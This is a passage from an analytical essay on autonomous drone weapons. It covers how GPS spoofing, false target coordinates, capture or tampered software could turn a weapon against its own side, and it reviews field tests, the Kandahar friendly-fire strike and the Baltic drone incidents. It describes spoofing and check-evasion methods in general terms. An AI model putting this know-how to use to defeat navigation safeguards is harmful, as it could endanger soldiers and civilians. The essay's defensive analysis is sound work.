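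The zone would work if the weapon checked it against a position from another source, even a fairly crude one. The cheap inertial unit in the earlier example drifted by 180 metres in ten minutes, which makes it poor for finding a trench but more than accurate enough to tell whether a drone is within three kilometres of its own airfield. The trench is harder to protect because its margin is only 300 metres, and the same unit would be off by about 400 metres after 15 minutes.

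The target class, *T*, is the other part of the rule that might protect the base. If *T* were "enemy tank" and the software could recognise one, a drone over the wrong airfield would find nothing to attack. If *T* is "any person", it includes everyone on the base, from pilots and cooks to the mechanics who loaded the drone, so every attack there is wrong unless an enemy happens to be on the base.

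Intermediate target classes, such as "armoured vehicle", protect friendly forces only to the extent that they look different from the enemy. A weapon limited to armoured vehicles would not target people on foot at a friendly base, but it would target the base's own armour, and two armies that bought from the same factories may have the same vehicles. Under an "any person" rule, better recognition of people wouldn't help, because the software would find the people at the base more reliably.

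Drones may already have followed orders this broad in combat. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), drawing on a report in New Scientist, describes a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters from a Ukrainian manufacturer flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The story rests on one developer's account, and Kyiv has not officially confirmed it, according to a later article in Small Wars Journal (2026). If it is accurate, the target class was even wider than "any person", and the drones would attack Russian soldiers rather than Ukrainian ones only because of where people had sent them.

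### What an attack on the base requires

For a false position to turn an area attack on a friendly base, all of these have to be true:

- the weapon accepts the false position and goes on accepting it until it attacks;
- the offset has roughly the right length and direction to put the base inside the shifted box;
- the weapon can reach the base and is armed when it gets there;
- people or objects on the base belong to the target class;
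- no independent check blocks the attack;
- nobody calls the weapon off in time.

The owner settles several of these six conditions before launch, so treating them as six fairly small probabilities and multiplying them would understate the danger. A drone with a bare area rule, a target class of "any person" and no radio link meets the last three on every flight. The enemy then only has to create a suitable offset that lasts long enough, and if the drone was launched from the base itself, the base is usually already within its range.

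In an invented example, the enemy feeds one drone in 20 a false position that makes it treat a friendly base as part of its attack area. If the drones rely on that position alone, one in 20 attacks the base. If the owner adds an independent check that catches 99 false positions out of 100, the figure falls to one in 2,000, even though spoofing is no harder. The difficulty of spoofing in practice affects only the share of drones that are spoofed, which this example sets at one in 20.

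The 99 per cent figure is far more plausible for the base than for the trench. Suppose the weapon compares its satellite position with its inertial position and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set threshold. The threshold has to allow for ordinary drift, or the alarm would go off on every long flight. If the designer sets it at three times the 180 metres that the cheap unit drifts in ten minutes, the threshold is 540 metres. The 11 km offset for the base is about 20 times that, but the 500 metre offset for the trench is below it, so the drone would attack the trench without raising an alarm.

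An enemy could avoid a sudden disagreement by shifting the false position gradually, but a large offset would then take a long time to build up. Suppose a check catches any shift faster than one metre per second, again an invented figure. Scaleout's drone flies at roughly 20 metres per second, so it needs 500 seconds to cover ten kilometres. In that time the offset could grow to 500 metres, enough to reach the trench. An offset large enough to reach the base would take at least 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

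People are also more likely to notice the large offset. The crew know where their runway is, so they can see that a drone reporting a position 11 km away before take-off is wrong. A supervisor with a working link may see the drone turn back towards home, and a basic camera check could distinguish an airfield from a trench line. An offset of 500 metres at the front is harder to notice because the ground and the soldiers look much the same on both sides.

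An attack on a distant friendly base is more alarming than one on friendly troops nearby, but it is also easier to prevent by design. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its drone will never attack the airfield it came from, even if the drone kills soldiers in the nearest friendly trench.

### The Swedish drone and its map

Drones that choose a target within limits set by people have already dropped live explosives in tests. In January 2026 a small drone over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and bombed it. The strike drew press attention only in September. The drone was ALMA, made by BAE Systems and running Scaleout's software, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль і вразив* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar story. ALMA was still at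 the concept stage, and Nordic Defence Sector's *how the industrial giants will scale up* mentions that BAE's Swedish arm, Bofors, presented it that same month. Bofors' press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

People still defined the mission, set the parameters and pressed the button that started it. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but did not intervene. Under Scharre's classification this was supervised operation, although the drone did not need the link to find, rank or attack the vehicle. Scaleout's own account names another aircraft, so it may describe a different flight, but it shows how the work was divided between people and software. Before the mission, people set the criteria that make one kind of target more valuable than another. In the air, the software scores everything it has detected and passes the highest-scoring object to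 the navigation module. It keeps updating the ranking, so the drone can change targets mid-mission without human approval.

According to the full headline of the TechRadar story *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), the drone relied on "a human-drawn map". A map can usefully restrict an autonomous weapon by marking where it may search or strike. Either way, it works like the box in an area rule. People draw the lines in true coordinates, but the drone compares them with its reported position, so an offset in that position moves every line on the ground, however carefully the map was drawn.

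Scaleout's software searched for military missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, a narrower set of targets than "any person". A drone like this over the wrong base would not target people on foot, but it might give a friendly command vehicle a high score.

The company reports that it estimated a target's position to within one or two metres by averaging over many camera frames and giving more weight to confident detections. Averaging removes random errors, because some frames put the vehicle too far left and others too far right, but it can't remove an offset that is the same in every frame. The average therefore settles very precisely on t + d. Scaleout's opening paragraph describes a mission with "no GPS-assisted handholding", but it later lists GPS drift among the errors the software must handle, so satellite positioning seems to have played some part.

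The offset would not make such a drone miss. If the vehicle disappears behind trees at position *t*, the software stores its position as *t + d* and steers until the drone's own reported position is *t + d*. The drone is then actually at *t*, above the vehicle, because the two errors cancel as long as the offset stays constant. A spoofed drone can therefore be as accurate as an unspoofed one against targets it has located with its own sensors, so accurate strikes don't show that it is attacking in the right place. The offset causes errors only when the software compares these positions with outside coordinates, such as the lines on a map.

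The errors also don't cancel when a drone passes on its detections. Scaleout's system shares detections with the ground station and with other drones. If a spoofed scout records a vehicle at the false position t + d, a second drone will fly there to look for the vehicle, even if its own position is accurate.

### False target coordinates and the bomb near Kandahar

False target coordinates produce a similar disaster. An error of *e* in the coordinates moves the attack by +*e*, whereas an offset of *d* in the weapon's estimate of its own position moves it by −*d*. The sign matters less than the fact that, with false coordinates, the weapon's position estimate is correct, so cross-checking its navigation reveals no error.

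On 5 December 2001, a false position led an American bomber to strike friendly forces near the village of Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar. American Special Forces were fighting beside the men of Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader, and the Taliban held the ridges across the river. An American commander called for air strikes, and an Air Force controller on the ground used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the Taliban's coordinates for a B-52. The bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb, which landed on the American and Afghan command post.

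The following spring, Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, published in the Washington Post on 24 March, quoted a senior defence official who said that the controller had changed the receiver's battery without realising the effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, the receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and the airman radioed that location to the bomber without re-entering the target. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2002) adds that he had calculated the target's position minutes earlier in degrees, minutes and seconds for Navy F-18s, and was calculating it again because he now needed it in decimal degrees.

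Karzai survived, but the bomb killed three American soldiers and, by Loeb's count, injured 20. The Afghan toll is less certain. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, an account of that day's Pentagon briefing, listed five Afghan dead, and newspapers were still repeating that number in March. *friendly fire*, from the American television programme Frontline, reported that at least 23 of Karzai's fighters were killed and dozens of other people were wounded.

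A commander asked for this strike, a controller supplied the coordinates and a bomber crew released the bomb, with no autonomous weapon involved. The receiver correctly displayed its own position, so it had not been spoofed. The bomb also seems to have worked. Its tail kit steers it to whatever coordinates it receives, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* gives its normal accuracy as within 13 metres.

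The receiver did have a fallback, but it caused the problem. When the receiver lost power, it lost the target's coordinates and replaced them with another valid position, its own. That default is right for a lost hiker but about the worst possible for someone calling in a bomber, because it displays the coordinates that must never be sent as a target. A blank screen would have been harmless, though it would have added a minute's delay while the controller entered the target again.

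The wrong numbers would also have looked fairly normal. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so two places two kilometres apart differ in latitude by at most 0.02 of a degree. The controller had also just switched coordinate formats, so he could not compare the new figures with the old ones digit by digit. Several people handled the coordinates after that, but the bomber crew had no separate source for them, just as the Patriot crew in Kuwait had no separate source for the Tornado's identity.

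A no-attack zone would have worked here. The bomb's own position was accurate, so a zone around the command post would have been in the right place, and the false target would have fallen inside it. Somebody would have had to keep the zone up to date, which is not trivial for a headquarters that moves with the fighting, but the software only needs to compare the target with a list of friendly positions before release. This check is useless if the weapon is wrong about its own position, but it works very well against false target coordinates, provided that an enemy who can change the target can't also change the list.

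Investigators could reconstruct the error because the people who handled the number remembered what they did with it. The article in Small Wars Journal argues that responsibility becomes harder to trace once software selects and attacks targets by itself. A false position makes this worse because a spoofed drone's log records the reported position, so it would show every attack inside the box. The mission would appear successful unless somebody compared the log with the locations of the craters.

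Old data can make target coordinates wrong even when no equipment fails and no enemy interferes. After a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, Air Force Times quoted Matviyuk, a developer of semi-autonomous weapons. He had no inside knowledge but thought the weapon had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. Former military officials blamed people rather than AI for feeding out-of-date information into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform. A no-attack zone around every school might have prevented the strike, but only if whoever drew the zones had used a newer list of schools.

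## What position spoofing has been shown to do

To turn an area attack on a friendly base, an enemy has to do more than make a receiver show the wrong place. Spoofing can have four results, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- *acceptance*: a receiver reports a false position as its own;
- *diversion*: the vehicle leaves its course as a result;
- *steering*: the vehicle goes where the spoofer wants it to go;
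- *attack*: a weapon strikes something that it would otherwise have left alone.

Some published demonstrations assume that a drone would accept a false signal. In *GPS Spoofing on UAV Simulation using Ardupilot*, for example, Li and Song (2025) wrote false coordinates directly into a simulated drone's navigation software. This shows how a drone reacts to a false position, but not whether a radio signal could make it accept one.

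### Field tests on small drones

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a June 2012 test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a university-owned drone at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The drone was hovering about 18 metres off the ground when false signals from a hilltop some 620 metres away took over its receiver. The signals made the drone appear to drift, so the autopilot flew it the opposite way to compensate. When they made it appear to climb, it dropped towards the ground.

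In the test, the spoofer got the drone to accept false signals, diverted it and briefly steered it. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone this way. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control, and the team acknowledged that its control was rough. Shepard and colleagues say that making a drone crash is easy but fine control is hard, because the spoofer must constantly know the drone's true position to within metres and estimate where the autopilot is trying to go. They thought in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could build a comparable spoofer with a year's work, and that this was far harder than building a jammer.

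The drone dropped because its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, and the false speed corrupted the estimate. This happened even though the drone measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. An engineer who looked only at the list of sensors could easily have missed this dependence on GPS, because the altimeter looks like an independent check.

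Accounts differ on whether the drone had its normal defences. Shepard and colleagues say it was in its stock configuration. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the manufacturer sold its drones with a mode for flying without GPS, but that this mode was off because the test was about a drone that relied on GPS. The drone may have come with the mode installed but switched off. Either way, it would have had to detect the spoofing before it could switch to that mode.

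*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) sets out the theory of how a spoofer could take control of a drone. It counts a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's estimates of its position and velocity. This differs from capture in the military sense, because the drone's owner may still have a working link to it and its software is unaltered. The researchers simulated what a spoofer could do with a captured drone, and their field test ended in a crash. The study is therefore evidence that a real aircraft can accept false GPS signals and be diverted by them, but its evidence for longer steering comes mainly from simulation.

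Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) argued in *Tractor Beam* that this model of a drone was too simple, because real consumer drones have a fallback for GPS failure. The team, mostly from the South Korean university KAIST, wanted a defence against drones carrying explosives. Jamming may stop such a drone over an airport, leaving the explosives there, so the team looked for a way to lead the drone somewhere safe.

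A study of four drone models found that all of them abandoned their planned route and hovered using other sensors when they lost GPS. When a signal returned, two DJI drones went back to hovering by GPS, even if the new signal was false. A Parrot drone resumed its route. A 3DR drone kept hovering with its other sensors until a pilot gave it a new command, so false signals had no further effect on it.

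The researchers moved the DJI drones by exploiting their hovering, which is ordinarily a harmless fallback. A hovering drone corrects any apparent drift, so if false signals show it sliding east, it flies west for as long as the apparent drift lasts.

The team ran ten field trials on each of three models. The largest error in direction was about 19 degrees for one DJI drone, under 3 degrees for the other and about 10 degrees for the Parrot. Over a kilometre, an error of 19 degrees puts a drone about 330 metres to one side, and an error of 3 degrees about 50 metres. The team tested its method for the 3DR drone, which keeps the drone from entering its fallback, only in simulation. In the field trials the team steered drones in a chosen direction but not to a chosen place, although a spoofer who could track the drone could correct its course on the way. The spoofer would also have to recognise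 the model and already know its fallback.

The drones were vulnerable because they accepted whatever signal came back. Noh and colleagues write that the recovery procedure "was designed without considering GPS spoofing". Its designers had a sensible reason for it, since drones often lose GPS briefly among tall buildings and owners would not want them to abandon their routes each time. A weapon that resumes its mission as soon as it regains a signal has the same weakness, even if it behaves safely while the signal is lost.

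An earlier demonstration is more directly relevant to area rules. According to Noh and colleagues, Huang and Yang showed in 2015 that they could make a DJI drone land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. The drone applied the no-fly rule outside the zone only because its position was false. An area rule also depends on the position a weapon receives, but it governs attacks instead of landings.

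### Spoofing one drone to disturb a swarm

A spoofed drone can also disturb neighbours that have accurate positions. Drones in a swarm share their positions, and each one's software combines the aims of reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying in formation. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) gives an example with five drones. One drone is steering round an obstacle when false signals shift its neighbour away from it. The formation now seems too stretched, so the software pulls the first drone towards its neighbour. This pull outweighs the command to avoid the obstacle, and the drone flies into the obstacle.

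The researchers tested two well-known control algorithms in a simulator. Vicsek gives priority to the formation, whereas Olfati-Saber gives priority to avoiding obstacles. Swarms had 5, 10 or 15 drones, and a single drone received an offset of 5 or 10 metres. None of the missions had a collision without spoofing. For each combination, a search program then tried to find an attack in each of 100 missions that would make an unspoofed drone collide or stop making progress. The better of two search programs succeeded in these shares of missions:

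| Control algorithm | Offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms did worse because they were denser, which left less room to dodge. The other search program found attacks in 48.8 per cent of Vicsek missions and in none of the Olfati-Saber missions. A developer who had only that program might have concluded that Olfati-Saber was safe, although it was the more vulnerable of the two.

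These percentages are the share of missions in which a computer, after repeated attempts, found at least one attack that worked, not the chance that an enemy would succeed on a given day. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the swarm's route, the obstacle's location and the control algorithm. With five drones using the Vicsek algorithm and a 10 metre offset, a random search found a working attack in only 8 per cent of missions.

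The spoofing diverted drones, but so far only in simulation. The simulation left out wind and other disturbances, used missions of fixed length with obstacles in fixed places, and inserted the false positions by software. Both algorithms also relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions, so a drone with a camera or a rangefinder might have detected and avoided the obstacle.

For an armed swarm, the main danger from this effect is crashes, because the unspoofed drones still have accurate positions and an onboard area rule would still apply to the right ground. The small size of the offsets in the study is more worrying for defenders. Yao and colleagues note that most detection methods ignore offsets under 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large.

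### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

Iran claims to have steered an American military drone to a landing. In December 2011 it displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating, with only minor damage. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it to fly on autopilot. According to the engineer, they then fed it false positions, so that it landed near Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran, while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

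American officials rejected this. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Reuters that Iran had nothing to do with the loss, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. The Air Force said it knew the cause but would not release it, and that it had looked into a combination of pilot error and technical malfunctions. Other officials, quoted in the News Tribune, said Iran had merely picked up a drone that lost contact with its controllers and came down relatively intact.

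If the engineer's account is true, Iran steered the drone to a place it had chosen, which is far more impressive than anything the researchers did. But the account comes from an anonymous member of a team that Iran had assigned to the drone, at a time when Iran was boasting about the drone. Shepard and colleagues call the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals.

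The size of the offset is another reason to doubt the claim. The drone's base was on the far side of the border, so by the time the drone landed, its reported position must have been at least 225 kilometres from its true one. A large aircraft's inertial navigation system typically drifts by only a kilometre or two an hour, so even a crude check of the reported position against the inertial one would have exposed the deception. The claim can therefore be true only if the drone also made no such check or ignored the result.

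The American account also has weaknesses. The drone was in surprisingly good condition for an aircraft that had simply malfunctioned. The Air Force had its own reasons to deny an Iranian success, and it published nothing that an outsider could check. Iran's claim looks more doubtful than not, but neither side has proved its case.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones into NATO countries by spoofing. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, sets out the accusation and the damage. The drones included long-range ones that Ukraine had launched at refineries and ports in Russia, as well as interceptors for stopping Russian drones. One hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia, the first time an allied jet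 had brought down a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters, closed the airport and cleared parliament. (The drone that wounded two people in a Romanian apartment block later that month was Russian, and does not belong with these cases.)

Much of the public evidence concerns the transmitters. According to Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), Darius Kuliesius, the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said Russia had increased its spoofing antennas from three in early 2025 to 36. The antennas are in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. He said they could reach up to 450 kilometres. Livingstone adds that interference rises whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. Russia denies interfering with signals and calls the accusations a Western smear.

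If the count is right, Russia can clearly spoof receivers across much of the region, but it is less certain that it spoofed these particular drones. The 450 kilometre figure probably describes aircraft at high altitude, because satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. At that distance, a transmitter near the ground has a clear line only to aircraft above roughly 12 kilometres, about as high as airliners fly. A drone at 1,000 metres drops below the transmitter's horizon after about 130 kilometres, and Estonia is about 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad at its nearest point. A low-flying drone that strayed into Estonia must have passed much closer to Kaliningrad earlier in its flight, or met interference from somewhere else.

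Jamming could also explain some of the incidents. A jammed drone that continues on inertial navigation drifts off its route. The cheap unit in the earlier example would be about 6.5 kilometres off after an hour and 58 kilometres off after three, easily enough to cross a border that runs alongside its planned route. Rising interference during Ukrainian raids fits either explanation, since a country defending its refineries would have reason both to jam and to spoof. Lithuania blames spoofing, and Livingstone describes false coordinates sending the drones off course, but the same article also refers to the interference as jamming. A record of received signals recovered from a drone's wreck would be much better evidence than a count of antennas.

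Russia's intentions are even harder to establish. To protect a refinery, Russia only has to divert the drone, and it may not much care where the drone goes. The incidents are good evidence that electronic interference diverted drones, and spoofing was the likely cause of at least some diversions, but they are weak evidence that anybody steered a drone to Latvia.

Ukraine's own interference also seems to have diverted a drone as a side effect. NATO fighters shot down a Russian Gerbera drone over Lithuania on the night of 15 September, and Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that Ukrainian electronic warfare had apparently knocked it off course, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026). "Electronic warfare" covers both jamming and spoofing, and nothing in his statement suggests that Ukraine meant to send the drone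 to Lithuania, which supports Ukraine.

UNITED24 Media's *Lithuania’s President Signals Russia May Be Sending Drones* reports that Nausėda has also said Moscow may be sending some of the drones into Baltic and Polish airspace on purpose, to destabilise countries that support Kyiv. In August, Lithuania warned that Russia might use Ukrainian drones to attack Baltic infrastructure and let Ukraine take the blame, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026). If Russia did this, a wreck with Ukrainian parts would no longer show who had launched the drone or what had sent it off course.

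### How close the depot strike comes to a spoofed attack

The Latvian depot incident is the closest case to spoofing causing a weapon to attack. A strike drone hit a target in an allied country that its owner did not want to hit. Whether spoofing caused an attack depends on what the drone was doing at the time. It may have flown until its false position matched the coordinates of its Russian target and then dived, in which case the false position caused the attack. Or it may have run out of fuel, or flown into the depot by accident, with its warhead still armed.

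Forests and fields cover most of Latvia, so a drone that came down at random would probably not hit an oil depot. The drone could have found the Latvian tanks itself if it used a camera to look for fuel tanks at the end of its flight, or Russia could have chosen the depot if it had precise control over where the drone went. But hitting a depot is weaker evidence of targeting than it seems, because a drone that hits a depot gets far more attention than one that lands in a forest.

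A person had sent the drone to attack a particular refinery or port. Even on the worst reading, a false position would have moved that attack somewhere else, and the drone probably did not choose its own target. A weapon with an area rule would also choose its own target after being diverted.

In the field tests, researchers controlled where a drone went, but they were usually within a few hundred metres of it and could watch what it did. In the Baltic incidents, drones ended up many kilometres off course, apparently without anybody controlling where they came down. A deliberate attack on a distant friendly base would require both diverting a drone that far and controlling where it came down, so attacks on nearby friendly troops, or on a village that nobody chose, seem more likely.

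The lack of a clear example among these incidents is only mildly reassuring, because a military that had killed its own soldiers in this way might not announce it, and might not be able to tell from the drone's log that it had happened.

### Encrypted signals and checks on the signal itself

Encrypted military signals are the most direct defence against spoofing. Shepard and colleagues thought they would be "incredibly difficult to spoof". But Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that even modern combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation. These judgements date from 2011 and 2012, so neither is a good guide to military signals in 2026.

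Encryption does not stop jamming, so a drone's security also depends on what it does when it loses the military signal. Some experts suggested that the RQ-170 might have switched to civilian GPS, in which case Iran would only have had to jam the encrypted signal, which it could not fake, and then fake the civilian one. This is conjecture about that drone, but the design mistake is easy to make because a civilian position is better than none in peacetime. Against an enemy who can spoof civilian signals, this fallback makes the encryption almost worthless.

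Civilian receivers can check the signal for signs of spoofing. A meter can detect unusually high total radio power, but Shepard and colleagues warn that it will usually miss a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. Software can look for traces of the real signal underneath the false one, but reflections from buildings and terrain produce similar traces, especially when the receiver is moving. Additional antennas can show that all the signals come from the same direction, which reveals spoofing because real satellites are spread across the sky, but they add cost and weight to the drone.

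Authentication can also leave a drone exposed to spoofing between checks. The civilian schemes under discussion in 2012 would have checked each GPS signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers six kilometres in that time, so it could reach the wrong place and attack before the next check.

### Detecting spoofing from the drone's motion

A drone can look for signs of spoofing in its own movement. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study at East Texas A&M University that tried this with recordings of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks used a single false location, and others used false coordinates that changed over time. The researchers kept 22 entire flights for testing, so that the software could not do well just by recognising a flight from its training.

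In one comparison, eight AI models labelled short stretches of flight as normal or abnormal without using GPS data. The best had already been trained on other kinds of data recorded over time. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5 per cent when given ten consecutive readings.

This score combines two things: the share of abnormal stretches that the model catches, and the share of its alarms that are correct. The usual measure of this kind, known as F1, is

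F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where *R* is the share caught and *P* is the share of alarms that are correct. If the university used it, a score of 97.5 per cent does not fix either error rate. The model could catch every abnormal stretch while about 5 per cent of its alarms were false, or it could raise no false alarms and miss about 5 per cent of the abnormal stretches. For a weapon these are very different faults, because a miss may kill people whereas a false alarm probably only wastes a mission.

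Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long flight. Suppose the model wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of normal stretches. On a normal flight of 100 stretches, it would raise 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the errors were independent, only about 8 flights in 100 would have none. A weapon that aborted at the first alarm would rarely finish a mission. Its designer could require several alarms in a row before it aborted, but it would then take longer to respond to spoofing.

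False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use. More than half of the recorded flights involved spoofing, but real missions are unlikely to encounter it that often. If only one stretch in 100 were abnormal, the same error rates would make about 72 per cent of alarms false, and operators would soon be tempted to switch the detector off.

The method has the advantage of checking the GPS signal without having to trust it. But a drone flies according to its reported position, so its motion reveals spoofing only if the false position makes it move oddly or contradicts its motion sensors. An offset that was present at take-off and never changed might let the drone fly normally and go undetected. The researchers have so far tested the method only on recordings, and they plan to run it during a flight next.

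### Flying without satellites

False satellite signals cannot mislead a drone that navigates without satellites. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot's control. According to the Navy's release, carried by Seapower Magazine as *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the drone used ordinary cameras, motion sensors and electronics. It recognised the ship by its shape, and its software predicted the deck's rise and fall so it could land gently. The Navy says the software is ready for operational testing and should work on aircraft from small quadcopters to large combat drones.

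Landing on a pitching deck is difficult, but it requires the drone to know its position relative to a ship it can see, whereas obeying an area rule requires it to know its position on a map. A camera can correct the drift of the motion sensors if the drone recognises a landmark whose coordinates it already has. Open water has no landmarks, and fields under snow may have few that a camera can tell apart. The release gives no figures for how far the drone strayed from its intended route, which would be the most important number for a weapon with an area rule.

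An enemy can also interfere with cameras, for example with smoke or decoys. These methods only work within the camera's view, so an enemy could not use them to mislead a whole group of drones from many kilometres away. However, a drone that doesn't use satellite navigation loses a position fix that is accurate to a few metres when nobody is interfering with the signal. A designer who keeps both sources can compare them, but must decide which one the weapon should use when they disagree, and whether it may attack before the disagreement is resolved.

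## Captured weapons and hidden location triggers

Better navigation does not protect a weapon's owner once an enemy controls the weapon. The enemy may physically possess it, send it commands over its own link, or have altered its software before or during deployment. These kinds of capture differ in what the enemy must know, what warning signs the owner gets, and how many weapons are at risk.

### The object, the link and the software

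An enemy who finds a crashed drone has one drone and whatever ammunition is left on it. To use it again, the enemy must learn how to arm it and give it orders, perhaps from a manual, a prisoner or other wrecks. The owner knows that the drone did not return, but can't tell from its absence whether it was captured or sank in a river. Iran publicly displayed the RQ-170, but an enemy who meant to reuse a drone would keep the capture secret. The direct harm ends when the ammunition runs out. The indirect harm can be larger, because engineers can study the drone, and any weakness they find is probably present in every other drone of that model.

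Taking over the command link is harder than jamming it, because the enemy has to get past any codes that protect the link and send commands that the weapon accepts as its owner's. The harm can spread to every weapon within range that uses the same codes, or stop at one weapon if each has its own. The owner may see a drone ignore an order or turn the wrong way, but a fault or jamming could look much the same.

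Sometimes a breach leaves no visible sign. In *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Best, Schmid and colleagues (2020) considered the drones that American border and disaster agencies use. They warn of "unknowable risk" when an operator is unaware of a breach. For example, a compromised drone scanning cargo at a port might report dangerous goods as safe.

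An enemy who can break a weapon's communications link but can't imitate its owner's commands can still choose when the weapon's fallback behavior begins. If that behavior is lethal, the enemy may not need any further control.

Altering the software requires the most knowledge. The enemy needs access to a supplier or to the channel that delivers updates, and must understand the software well enough to change one behaviour without breaking the rest. But the owner may notice nothing before the first attack, and the change will affect every weapon that receives the altered version.

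Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, explains why suppliers are a weak point. Much of the technology comes from private companies, and militaries often have to add security to components designed for civilian use. Any bought component may contain a backdoor, which is a hidden way in left on purpose, or an ordinary coding error that is just as useful to an enemy.

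Vignard also cites Michael Gilmore, who was the Pentagon's director of operational testing in 2014. After a review that year, Gilmore concluded that nearly all the American weapons systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. His finding shows that serious faults can survive a long and expensive development programme, but it is poor evidence about any particular weapon in 2026, because engineers may have fixed those faults or introduced new ones since.

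### Why a bare area rule is easy to reuse

If a weapon follows an area rule with the target class "any person", only the coordinates direct its attacks at one side of the war rather than the other. A captor who can change them can therefore use the weapon against its original owners without new software.

A captured drone that attacks only one model of tank is much less useful to the army that drives that tank. To use it against other targets, the captor would have to replace the part of the software that recognises targets, which requires suitable images, some expertise and a way to load the new software.

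Fresh authorisation protects a weapon whatever its target class. The owner can sign each set of coordinates digitally with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. A captor who takes the drone apart finds only the public key, which cannot produce valid signatures, so the drone rejects any coordinates the captor enters.

However, a signature does not protect against a false position, because it remains valid wherever the offset moves the attack. An expiry time limits this danger. If each authorisation lasts two hours, a drone that takes a captor a day to recover and prepare will no longer attack. No software lock can stop the captor from discarding the computer and reusing the motors and explosives, but building a new weapon from parts is far more work than typing in new coordinates.

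### How nuclear locks make a stolen weapon useless

The United States began fitting locks to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when some of its bombs sat on allied aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, describes several devices that control who can use a weapon and when:

- A *permissive action link* prevents arming or launch until somebody enters the right code.
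- A *command disablement system* lets people disable essential components without an explosion.
- An *active protection system* senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them.
- A *trajectory sensing subsystem* keeps the weapon from arming until it has registered the motion of its own delivery, such as a missile's acceleration.

Not every American weapon has all of these. Modern safety rules require two independent switches in the firing system, so a flaw in one leaves the other working. One opens only for a signal that shows human intent, and the weapon cannot store that signal, so a person has to enter it. The other opens only after the weapon has followed the expected trajectory.

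The handbook also sets a numerical standard for accidents. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The chapter gives no comparable number for a skilled thief. Such a number would be hard to estimate because a thief, unlike lightning, can try a different approach after the first one fails.

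A nuclear weapon does nothing without its code, whereas a drone with a lethal fallback keeps attacking when an input is missing. American policy is to regain control of a stolen nuclear weapon immediately, so the lock mainly has to give guards time to recover it. A drone, however, comes down among enemy troops, and usually nobody will come to recover it.

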